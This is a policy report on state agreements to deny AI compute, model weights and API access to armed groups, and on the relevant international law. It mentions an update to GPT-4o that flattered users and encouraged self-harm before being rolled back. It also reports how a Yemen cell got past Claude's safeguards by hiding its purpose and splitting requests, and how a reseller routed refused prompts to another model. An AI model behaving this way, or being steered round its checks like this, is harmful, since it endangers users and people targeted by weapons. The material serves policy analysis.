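# Agreements between states to deny computing power, model weights and API access to armed non-state groups

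## What would states be promising to withhold, and from whom?

States have long promised not to arm each other's rebels, and they could extend that promise to advanced AI. They would agree to deny armed non-state groups ("armed groups") the computing power that AI models run on, the files that make a model work, and access to models over the internet. Armed groups are organised groups that use force and do not act under the lawful authority of a state, such as insurgents, militias and terrorist organisations.

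States' older promises not to arm such groups cover goods that governments own or license. A defence ministry that undertakes to send no rifles across a border can keep its word by locking its depots and refusing export licences. But companies own most of the computers used for AI and the leading models, and they sell the use of both to the public. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial security dialogue, Kyle Chan puts the price of access to frontier models at several hundred dollars. Developers have published other models for free download. So a government could keep a promise not to supply AI while a group across the border bought access or downloaded a model from a website.

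### Compute, weights and API access

Compute is the processing power that trains a model or runs it. It comes from specialised chips, which a group can buy outright or rent from a cloud company. A chip that has left the warehouse is hard to get back, since somebody has to find it first. A rental ends when the company closes the account, and it leaves records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud company could add up each customer's use from its allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics:

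compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer who rents eight chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of capacity for thirty days would use about 8 × 10²¹ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is over a thousand times as many. The rental would appear in the logs, but its size alone would give nobody a reason to investigate.

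The logs also wouldn't show what the customer was doing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that when customers run their own model on rented bare hardware, monitoring the content might have to wait for advances in confidential computing (techniques for processing data without exposing it). A customer can also split the work among several companies, so each sees only a fraction of it. Much therefore depends on know-your-customer checks, which banks developed against money laundering and which establish who the customer is before the company rents anything out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding logs tied to a verified identity, so that a regulator could trace a rental to a person and have it stopped.

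Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, an armed group has to steal it or get it from an insider. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can download it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Beijing group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such a release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse the release.

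A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, as it can with a model it hosts itself. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It has no way to do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the developer loses the power to monitor or limit the use of each downloaded copy, investigate abuse or shut the model down. A website may log the download, but it cannot log what happens on the machine where the copy ends up, or on any machine it is later moved to.

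Hardware still limits what a group can do with a downloaded model. The largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and adapt, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Withholding compute can therefore prevent some of the misuse that withholding weights no longer can, though it does little about models small enough to run on ordinary equipment.

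API access means sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on its provider's computers, without ever receiving the weights. The provider can screen customers, watch for misuse and cut someone off the same day. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists revoking access among the interventions that are lost once a model is fully open. The provider may also have better records of use than a company that only rents out chips, because the requests pass through its systems. But customer checks are harder for API access than for training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, because companies that train models are few, large and easy to identify, while API requests are tiny, arrive in enormous numbers and are often written by software. Published weights also weaken this control, because attackers may study an open model to find flaws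 that work against similar closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

### Not supplying, preventing, helping

A state could break three different promises in the same conflict. Suppose an armed group is fighting the government of a neighbouring country. One of the state's intelligence officers gives the group a paid account with an AI company. Separately, a cloud company in the state's capital rents servers to a trading firm that the group secretly owns. The state's government learns that the group owns the firm but does not tell the neighbour.

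Handing over the account breaks the state's promise not to supply the group directly. The server rental falls under a duty to prevent, which requires the state to stop people and companies under its jurisdiction from supplying the group. The silence would breach only a promise to help other states, by sharing names or by lending technical staff to governments that have none. The Security Council put all three kinds of promise into Resolution 1540, its 2004 decision on weapons of mass destruction.

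Governments can gain from blurring the promise not to supply armed groups with the duty to prevent supply. A state can truthfully say it has given a group nothing even if its companies have supplied that group. A promise not to supply requires little of a government that backs no rebels, and mainly constrains sponsor states, those that already give armed groups money, weapons or shelter. The duty to prevent supply falls on different countries. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries, so most of the policing would fall to Washington and Beijing.

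Qi Haotian, another of the Brookings contributors, argues that commitments between states are not enough on their own, because companies, research groups and individual developers stand between the government and the user. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that technology firms should recognise their possible legal responsibility when their products contribute to violations of international law, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

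Zheng Lefeng, also writing for Brookings, gives a reason to take the promise to help seriously. Malicious users go to whichever system has the weakest rules, so strict controls in two countries push them towards a third. Many governments lack the staff to enforce any controls.

### What form the promise could take

A treaty would bind only the states that ratify it. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed recent proposals for AI agreements and found that most proponents want treaties, while others think ratification is infeasible in the short to medium term. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on AI, took that form.

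The Security Council could act faster than states negotiating a treaty, because a decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter binds every member state at once, including those that would never have signed. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and a permanent member that backs an armed group has a motive to do so.

States whose companies make the goods could instead agree on guidelines about whom to refuse, and each could enforce them through its own export law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has worked this way since the 1970s. This approach suits compute and closed AI models fairly well, because few countries host the companies that supply them, but it works poorly for published weights.

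The last form is a political statement, which creates no legal duty. On 11 September 2026 the Security Council issued one on terrorism, stressing that states need to cooperate against terrorist use of new technologies, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports. Even statements without legal force can be hard to agree on. This was the Council's first such statement on terrorism in five years, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes reportedly tense talks over whether to name specific groups and how to word the passage on technology.

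No treaty devoted to denying AI to armed groups had come to light by December 2026. The closest negotiations mostly concern states' own use of AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey of 2025 by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes talks on autonomous weapons and on AI in the military domain. The first UN-hosted meeting on military AI, in June 2026, was an "informal exchange", according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The resolution behind it had passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations record shows the United States and Russia among the five. The United States and China both stayed out of a non-binding declaration at the 2026 summit on military AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Their presidents did agree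 in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Who counts as an armed group

Governments disagree about who counts as an "armed non-state actor" because the definition affects who may receive help. A government facing an uprising wants the term to cover every rebel, while a state that backs the rebels may call them a liberation movement or even the country's rightful government. The term "non-state actor" is broader, and in the Brookings essays it includes hackers, criminal organisations and lone individuals.

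States could define the groups they deny access to by whether those groups act under lawful authority. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor, for its own purposes, as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This definition covers new groups without being updated, but it leaves out a militia that fights on a government's lawful orders, however brutal the militia is. It also does not settle whose authority is lawful, which the parties to a civil war dispute and a cloud company's sales staff can hardly be expected to decide.

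The alternative is for the company to check each customer's name against a sanctions list and refuse any match. These lists can be thorough. The Security Council's entry for the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian branch of Al-Qaida, gave ten aliases, some in several spellings. But a list covers only the groups that its keepers could agree on, and it misses front companies whose names aren't on it. Lists also lag behind events, as the cases of two groups that became governments show.

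Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of the Al-Nusrah Front, which the Security Council's sanctions committee had listed in May 2014. In December 2024 the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, headed the coalition that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and he became Syria's president. The UN notice *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* records that the committee took HTS off its list only on 27 February 2026. HTS therefore remained under the UN's arms embargo for almost fifteen months while its leader ran the country, although the group had dissolved in the meantime.

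China at first objected to removing HTS from the UN sanctions list. Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Massoud (2026), *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list*, attributed this less to HTS than to Beijing's desire to influence how Damascus treats ETIM, a Uighur militant group. National lists changed at different times. The United States revoked the group's designation as a Foreign Terrorist Organization in July 2025 but kept another terrorist designation in force until 24 August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*. In the spring of 2026, a company would have found HTS on the US Treasury's list but not on the UN list.

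The Taliban's position is still unsettled. They took Kabul in August 2021, and Russia recognised their government in July 2025. *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia*, from IANS, reports that no other state had done so by early November 2026, although China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan accept Taliban ambassadors. The United States can still use sanctions as a bargaining tool. The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* lists Treasury Department licensing and the question of UN credentials among US means of pressure. The Security Council moved the Taliban to a separate sanctions list in 2011, so a promise tied to the list for ISIL and Al-Qaida would not cover them.

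Defining armed non-state groups by their lack of lawful authority would not produce agreement either. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, spoke in October 2026 of "military-technical cooperation" with the Taliban government, according to Boston 25 News' *Russia hosts a Taliban delegation, others for consultations on Afghanistan*. If that cooperation came to include AI servers, Moscow would call it cooperation between two governments, but a state that doesn't recognize the Taliban government could call it supplying an armed group.

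Now that they govern, the Taliban and HTS would also be expected to deny access to other armed groups, under an agreement that once shut them out. Pakistan accuses the Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, who carry out attacks across the border, and Ungar describes ETIM as close to the Syrian government.

Status can also change in the opposite direction, and then the differences between compute, weights and API access matter again. When a government falls, a foreign provider can close that government's accounts within the hour. But servers in the capital, and any weights stored on them, go to whoever seizes the building.

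## What do armed groups use AI for, and what access does it take?

UN monitors mostly describe armed groups using AI to translate statements, edit videos and reach recruits. An ordinary chatbot account or a small model downloaded to a good laptop is enough for these tasks. Using AI for weapons work is rarer. The clearest case, from Yemen, became known because an AI company investigated its own customers.

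The public record probably undercounts armed groups' use of downloaded models. An AI company can monitor its own accounts, and the UN's experts depend on what governments choose to tell them, but neither can see a model running in someone's home.

### Propaganda, recruitment and money

The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, is the fullest public account of ISIL, Al-Qaida and their affiliates. The team's experts found that these groups had become better at using AI, mainly for propaganda, and were using AI tools and visual effects in their recruiting material. AI translation let them reach audiences in several languages quickly. The experts did not consider this "a step change in capability".

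Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, describes ISIL videos with AI-generated newsreaders, in English and other languages. ISIL released one of them days after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. The group also needs somewhere to post its videos. According to the monitoring team, Tech Against Terrorism, which the UN launched in 2016, alerted platforms to 10,000 web addresses with terrorist content in one 30-day period.

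Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of UN counter-terrorism, told the Council in February 2026 that terrorist groups were increasingly using AI for recruitment, according to Global Issues' *Intensifying ISIL threat highlights need to step up counter-terrorism measures* (2026). Young people are a particular target. Indonesia told the monitoring team that extremists had recruited 110 minors through gaming platforms in 2025, though this method does not require AI.

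There is less evidence that armed groups use AI to raise money. Carmen Cantor, of the Council's counter-terrorism secretariat, told the Council in August 2026 that groups use AI tools for fundraising, among other purposes, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. But the large sums known to have been raised came from older methods. JNIM, Al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel, reportedly took about $50 million in one ransom. AI fraud is better documented among criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes a network of fake dating apps built to cheat their users. An armed group could copy the method with the same kind of account.

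### Planning and hacking

By July 2026 the UN Secretary-General was describing AI as a recurring feature of terrorist activity. *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, reports that investigators had found terrorists using AI for purposes well beyond propaganda, including selecting targets, countering surveillance and evading the police. The briefing doesn't name the groups involved or give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether the groups had changed their habits or investigators had started to look at suspects' chat histories.

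The monitoring team names one group, Al-Shabaab in Somalia, which was gradually adopting AI, along with encrypted messaging and satellite phones, to keep its operations secret and avoid interception. A chatbot account would be enough for most planning of this sort, but it leaves a record with the provider, so a group worried about interception has good reason to prefer a downloaded model, even a weaker one.

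ISIL and Al-Qaida still seem to be looking for people with hacking skills. The monitoring team records their appeals to computer experts, and in August 2025 an established hacker group called Cyber Jihad Movement pledged allegiance to Al-Qaida's de facto leader.

Criminals and state spies do most of the documented hacking with AI. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that the users of 67.3 percent of these accounts had sought offensive tools such as malware. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, so the figure doesn't measure how common such hacking is or how much of it armed groups do.

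Attackers need a strong model for serious intrusions, which usually means API access, and some steal that access. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model), and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, who used a key taken from a victim to run attacks for about three weeks.

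### Weapons software and drones

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance and control software for a rocket. It was also working on a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres and on another family of missiles. Anthropic found that the cell used the company's coding tool in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

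The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since the users returned within hours to ask Claude why. Anthropic found no sign that they had fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

Anthropic did not name the group. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot* says it was likely the Houthis, because they control much of northern Yemen. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* explains that the Houthis already assemble and manufacture weapons there from parts that arrive by sea. If the cell was Houthi, it had the support of a weapons industry but too few programmers.

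Drones are spreading much faster among armed groups than AI-guided weapons are. ISWAP, the Islamic State's affiliate in West Africa, carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, up from one in 2024, according to the monitoring team. It bought the parts on the open market and assembled the drones itself. The Pakistani Taliban have created a "TTP Air Force", according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. But a commercial drone flown by a pilot doesn't need an AI model, so an increase in drone attacks isn't evidence that armed groups are using more AI.

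A Russian case in Anthropic's report comes closer to a drone that chooses its own target. Anthropic judged that the developers were a small team of freelancers, not a state body, though they claimed government funding that the company could not verify. They set out to build a swarm of attack drones with a small onboard language model that could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards.

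The freelancers used Claude accounts to write the software, connecting through rented servers that hid their location. They also rented a machine with a graphics processor to train models. The finished system would have run on the drones' own chips. The freelancers weren't an armed group, but a well-funded armed group could hire people like them.

### The Libyan drones of 2020

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite an episode near Tripoli in March 2020 as the first time a machine hunted people without a human directing it. The claim goes back to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues, 2021), written for the Security Council, which devotes very little of its 548 pages to the episode.

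Forces supporting Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord were driving back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, the eastern commander who had tried to take the capital, according to the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The UN Panel of Experts wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small attack drone that circles until it finds a target.

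The "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft struck the convoys, and "remotely engaged" fits a drone with an operator at least as well as one without. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the panel also said that both kinds harassed the soldiers as they retreated. It wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. This shows what the panel thought the drone could do, but doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 picked out and attacked anyone unaided.

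The Independent noted at the time that the panel did not say whether anyone died in the attack. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* says it was unclear exactly who had deployed the drones, although the remains of one Kargu-2 were found in Libya. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) says only that the Kargu-2 was likely used.

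Libya is poor evidence that armed groups have autonomous weapons. According to the panel, the side of the internationally recognised government, which Turkey backed, used the drones against Haftar's forces. A promise to keep AI from groups that act without lawful authority would not have stopped the delivery of those drones.

### How much ability does AI add?

In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian measures the gain from AI against what an actor could already do. By that standard, the Yemen cell gained a good deal of programming labour from Claude. It already had hardware and knew how to work with it, and Claude did not give it a working rocket.

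The two companies that publish the most about misuse seem to disagree about how much AI helps hackers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published after OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, reported that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. It described lone operators running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

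The models improved during the eleven months between those two statements, which may explain some of the difference. The statements are also partly about different things. Speed adds little for a state agency with hundreds of hackers, but it may now let a group with two hackers attempt an operation that it couldn't have attempted before. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable ones, not typical ones.

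The evidence is weaker still for complete beginners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, but nobody knows what he could have done with just a search engine. To find out how much a model adds, researchers would have to set two groups of novices the same task and give the model to only one group. Records of banned accounts don't include such a comparison. Anthropic has also tested its models on simulated targeting and weapons tasks and found steady progress, but those tests measure what the models can do, and a novice may not get the same results with them.

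Biological weapons are the most feared use. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that a capable model running on local hardware, where no company can monitor it, would be the perfect assistant for a group seeking a weapon of mass destruction. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could shorten the search for obscure public information and make it understandable to a non-expert, as well as exercises in which models helped non-experts identify dangerous pathogens quickly. In these examples, AI makes information easier to find and understand, but a group would still need the materials and the laboratory skill. Qi makes the related point that AI design tools become most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials can cross borders.

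Anthropic's tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the company no longer says this about its current models. The five biological cases it published in September 2026 all involved working scientists, not armed groups. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. In another, safeguards on the stronger models limited a bird flu researcher to the weakest ones, and Anthropic estimated that those models helped mainly with clerical work. The company does not treat the cases as a sign that an attack is imminent. Because these scientists had training and laboratories, the cases are weak evidence of what an insurgent without either could do.

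### Which uses would denial hinder?

The table sets each use beside the evidence for it and the access that it takes.

| Use | Evidence among armed groups | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, translation, recruitment | Well documented for ISIL and Al-Qaida affiliates | Chatbot account, or a small downloaded model |
| Fundraising and fraud | UN officials mention AI in fundraising; the detailed fraud cases are criminal | Chatbot account, or a small downloaded model |
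| Planning and avoiding surveillance | UN reports, with few details; Al-Shabaab named for secrecy | Chatbot account, or a downloaded model |
| Hacking | Groups recruit hackers; most documented AI use is by criminals and states | Strong model, usually through an API |
| Weapons software | One cell in northern Yemen | Strong coding model while the work lasts, then an ordinary computer |
| Drones that choose targets | Feared; Russian freelancers have tried to build them | Coding model, some rented compute for training, a chip on the drone |
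| Biological weapons | Feared | Strong model, plus a laboratory and materials |

Losing API access would do the most harm to projects that need a strong model week after week, such as weapons software and hacking. The Yemen cell even relied on Claude to work out why its rocket had failed. But cutting off access does much less once the model has finished writing the software, because the software can run without it. Anthropic met this problem in Mali, where a consultant it judged to be working with the state intelligence service had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

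A ban by one company also achieves less if another company will take the customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In one of the biological cases, a reseller automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Cutting off an armed group's chatbot accounts would hardly affect its propaganda. The group could still translate and write with a model it had already downloaded, and the quality would probably be good enough. Keeping the weights of future models private would not change that, but it could make a difference in hacking and weapons design, where a stronger model may succeed at a task that a weaker one cannot do.

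Refusing to rent armed groups large amounts of compute would affect almost none of the uses that investigators have documented so far. It could stop a group from running the biggest open-weight models for many users at once, or from training a large model of its own, but no armed group is known to have tried either. The machine the Russian freelancers rented was too small an order to stand out. The Yemen cell's rocket used a flight computer about as powerful as a phone, and export controls on data-centre chips do not cover phones.

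An armed group could also receive finished drones with AI already on board. If a sponsor state supplied them, the group would not need an account, a download or a rented server, so cutting it off from AI companies would make no difference. Somebody would have to stop the shipment, or the sponsor would have to decide not to send it.

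## What does international law already require of states?

A state whose intelligence service gives foreign rebels an account with an AI company almost certainly breaks international law already. The rule against helping another country's rebels covers far more than weapons, and in the Americas it dates back to at least 1928. The law is less clear about a company that rents servers to the same rebels on its own initiative. The answer depends on who the rebels are, because the UN Security Council wrote its strictest rules for groups linked to ISIL and Al-Qaida and for anyone seeking weapons of mass destruction.

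### The rule against helping another state's rebels

Customary international law is the set of rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, whether or not they have signed a treaty. One of these rules, the principle of non-intervention, forbids states to coerce each other over matters that each may decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. In its 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, the UN General Assembly set out how this principle applies to rebels. The Assembly cannot make law for its members, but judges treat the members' consent to the declaration as evidence of what customary law requires.

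The declaration requires every state to refrain from organising, instigating, assisting or taking part in acts of civil strife or terrorism in another state. It must also refrain from "acquiescing in organized activities within its territory directed towards the commission of such acts". Both duties apply where the acts involve a threat or use of force. The passage on non-intervention also forbids states to "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate subversive, terrorist or armed activities" meant to overthrow another government by violence. A state can "assist" rebels by supplying computers as well as rifles, and the words "tolerate" and "acquiescing" cover governments that do nothing to stop such activities.

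The leading case is Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in 1986. The United States had backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one contra force, the FDN. American officials had also told the contras where Sandinista troops were and provided supply aircraft. A US reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter as a treaty, so the judges decided the case under customary international law, which binds all states. *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the ICJ's summary, records that twelve judges found a breach of the non-intervention rule and three did not.

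The ICJ held that arming and training the contras involved a threat or use of force against Nicaragua. Giving them money did not, although it was "undoubtedly an act of intervention". The court found that the United States had broken the rule of non-intervention by providing weapons, training, money, intelligence and logistical support. It exempted humanitarian aid, but only if the donor gave it to everyone in need in Nicaragua and not just to the contras and their dependants. A medical chatbot provided only to the rebels' field hospitals would therefore not be exempt.

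A state that helps rebels trying to overthrow a neighbouring government is intervening, even if the state itself wants only to put pressure on its neighbour. It is no defence that the rebels' cause is just. A government may invite foreign help, but the Court held that an opposition may not, because otherwise hardly anything would remain of the rule against intervention. The Court left aside the separate question of decolonisation.

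The Court admitted that states often broke the rule, but found that they had not claimed a new legal right to support rebels whose cause they liked. The United States, for example, had argued that it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua from attack. The judges concluded that the rule had survived, because even a state that broke it tried to justify its conduct under existing law.

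### What if the help is a model, a server or an account?

The 1986 judgment covers the clear cases. If a state gives rebels guidance software for their rockets and sends an instructor to teach them to use it, it is arming and training them. Giving them cash is funding, even if they spend some of it on a chatbot subscription. Supplying a general-purpose model, a rented server or a prepaid account falls somewhere between the two.

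Giving rebels an account on an AI model is most like giving them intelligence or logistical support. The Court counted both as intervention, but did not decide whether either would be a use of force on its own. It held only that not all of the American assistance necessarily involved force. The Court classed funding as intervention but not force, even though money can buy rifles. An account resembles money because its holder can use it for almost any purpose. A general-purpose account therefore probably counts as intervention, although one could argue that an account on which rebels can write missile software adds more to their firepower than a crate of rifles. A model that the sponsor has adapted for weapons work probably comes closer to force.

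The choice between these two labels has limited consequences for how the victim may respond. The Court held that even supplying weapons to rebels is not an "armed attack", and only an armed attack entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. A government therefore could not claim self-defence if it bombed a neighbour's data centre because the neighbour had let rebels use processors there. It could take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a duty it owed the neighbour under a trade agreement. The Court would not allow a third state to intervene by force on the victim's behalf.

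The rule is harder to apply to published weights. When a state laboratory releases a model for anyone to download, the rebels get it along with everyone else, and the state has coerced nobody. A sponsor could therefore evade the prohibition by publishing the model it wanted the rebels to have rather than sending it to them, and the government they are fighting would have to prove the sponsor's intent.

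In the Nicaragua case, the closest parallel to supplying a model was the CIA's decision in 1983 to give the FDN a manual on psychological operations in guerrilla war. The manual included advice on "neutralizing" judges and officials in front of the local population, after something resembling a trial. The Court held by fourteen votes to one that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law, partly because the people responsible for the manual already knew of allegations of atrocities. A state that gave a model to a group known for killing prisoners might be liable in the same way if the group used it to plan more killings. Evidence would be harder to gather than in Nicaragua, where the judges could read the manual. A model's answers depend on what the user asks, so only the logs would show what answers the group had received.

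### When are the group's attacks the sponsor's own?

Nicaragua also asked the Court to hold the United States responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras. The ICJ refused, ruling that the acts could be attributed to the United States only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The judges found that financing, training and equipping the contras was not enough, even combined with choosing their targets and planning their whole operation. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" over an organised group, but the ICJ kept its own test in a genocide case in 2007.

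By that standard, a state could run a targeting model for a rebel army without becoming responsible for each strike. It would still be responsible for providing the model, but it would probably avoid liability for war crimes the rebels committed with it.

API access complicates the question of control because the provider can end it at will. A committee of the US Congress had described the contras as an independent force over which the United States could exercise only one kind of control, "cessation of aid". In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice saw a potential for control in the contras' dependence, but asked for evidence that the United States had used it. A sponsor that hosts a model for rebels has a stronger form of this power, and may also be able to read everything they ask. Under the judgment, merely having that power would not amount to effective control, but using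 it to approve or refuse requests for each operation might.

If the sponsoring state's officials directed an AI agent to break into the neighbour's power grid and gave the rebels only the results, the intrusion would be the state's own act, whether or not it controlled the rebels.

### How far must a government police its companies?

In the Congo's case against Uganda, the ICJ (2005) confirmed the rule against sponsorship and tested the duty not to tolerate rebels. It held by sixteen votes to one that Uganda had broken the ban on force by fighting in the Congo, by occupying the district of Ituri and by giving irregular forces military, logistic, economic and financial support. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court found no credible evidence that Uganda had created one of these forces, the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, though Uganda had trained and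 supported it. The judges repeated, ASIL reports, that a state may not support another's internal opposition "with or without armed force". Because they ruled on the invasion and the support together, we cannot tell from the vote how they would have classed economic support alone.

Uganda argued in turn that Zaire, as the Congo was then called, had let anti-Ugandan rebels operate from its eastern border. The Court declined to treat Zaire's failure to act against them as toleration. In *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, the judge asked whether Zaire had been vigilant and who had to prove it, and he saw no evidence that its government had tried to control the rebels. Judge Kateka, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, objected that the Congo's inability to control its border was a theme throughout the judgment, and he thought the Court was treating the two countries unequally.

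In the Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ would not presume that a state knows of everything that happens on its territory. The United States had accused Nicaragua of letting weapons pass through to rebels in El Salvador. In August 1981 the Nicaraguan leader, Daniel Ortega, asked the American envoy, Thomas Enders, for reports on the traffic so that his government could control it. Enders refused because the reports would have exposed American sources. The court also thought it unreasonable to demand more diligence from Nicaragua than El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had achieved together.

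A government that does not know that a trading firm is a front for rebels therefore does not tolerate the firm's use of rented servers. Once the neighbouring country sends it the firm's name and some evidence, continued inaction looks much more like toleration. Zaire's excuse would also be hard to repeat, because a data centre is a large building with an owner, an electricity contract and billing records, and is usually not in a remote border area. The United States and China, which have the most powerful clusters, could hardly claim to lack the means to investigate.

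But customary law does not clearly require states to make companies check customers in advance. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not *knowingly* allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. A government that never asks its cloud companies who their customers are will seldom know that an armed group is among them. The neighbour may have found the front company by intercepting messages or running an informer, in which case it has the same reason as Enders to keep the details secret.

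Governments also take a risk when they act on a tip. Nicaragua had apparently closed an airstrip soon after the Americans complained, and the Court took the speed of the response as a strong sign that someone had been using the strip to supply the Salvadoran rebels. A government that shuts down a rebel account within hours may create similar evidence against itself, though this would show only that the account existed, not that the government was complicit.

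An occupying army has a heavier duty. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a note on the Court's later judgment on compensation, explains that Uganda had a duty of vigilance over rebel groups in Ituri because it had occupied the district. For any particular injury there, Uganda had to show that its failures were not the cause. An army occupying a city with a working data centre would presumably have a similar duty of vigilance over who used the machines.

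### The Security Council's rules on terrorism

The Security Council went further than customary law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Resolution 1373, adopted that month under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, forbids all states from giving "active or passive" support to people involved in terrorist acts. It also requires states to stop people on their territory from providing terrorists with money, economic resources or "financial or other related services".

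The UN Security Council clarified the scope of that obligation in June 2024 with Resolution 2734, issued in draft as *United States of America* (2024). The obligation covers help such as resources for recruitment or training, even when it is not connected to a particular attack. This matters for AI because armed groups mostly use it for propaganda and recruiting, and a prosecutor could rarely tie a translated video to a bombing.

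Resolution 1373 has no list of names, however, and the Council did not define terrorism in it. Each government decides whom it covers. For groups on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list ("listed groups"), Resolution 2734 removes that discretion and imposes two duties that bear on AI:

- Under paragraph 1(a), states must freeze a listed group's assets and ensure that none of their nationals, and nobody on their territory, makes funds or economic resources available for its benefit, directly or indirectly.
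- Under paragraph 1(c), states must prevent the supply of arms to the group, and also of "technical advice, assistance or training related to military activities".

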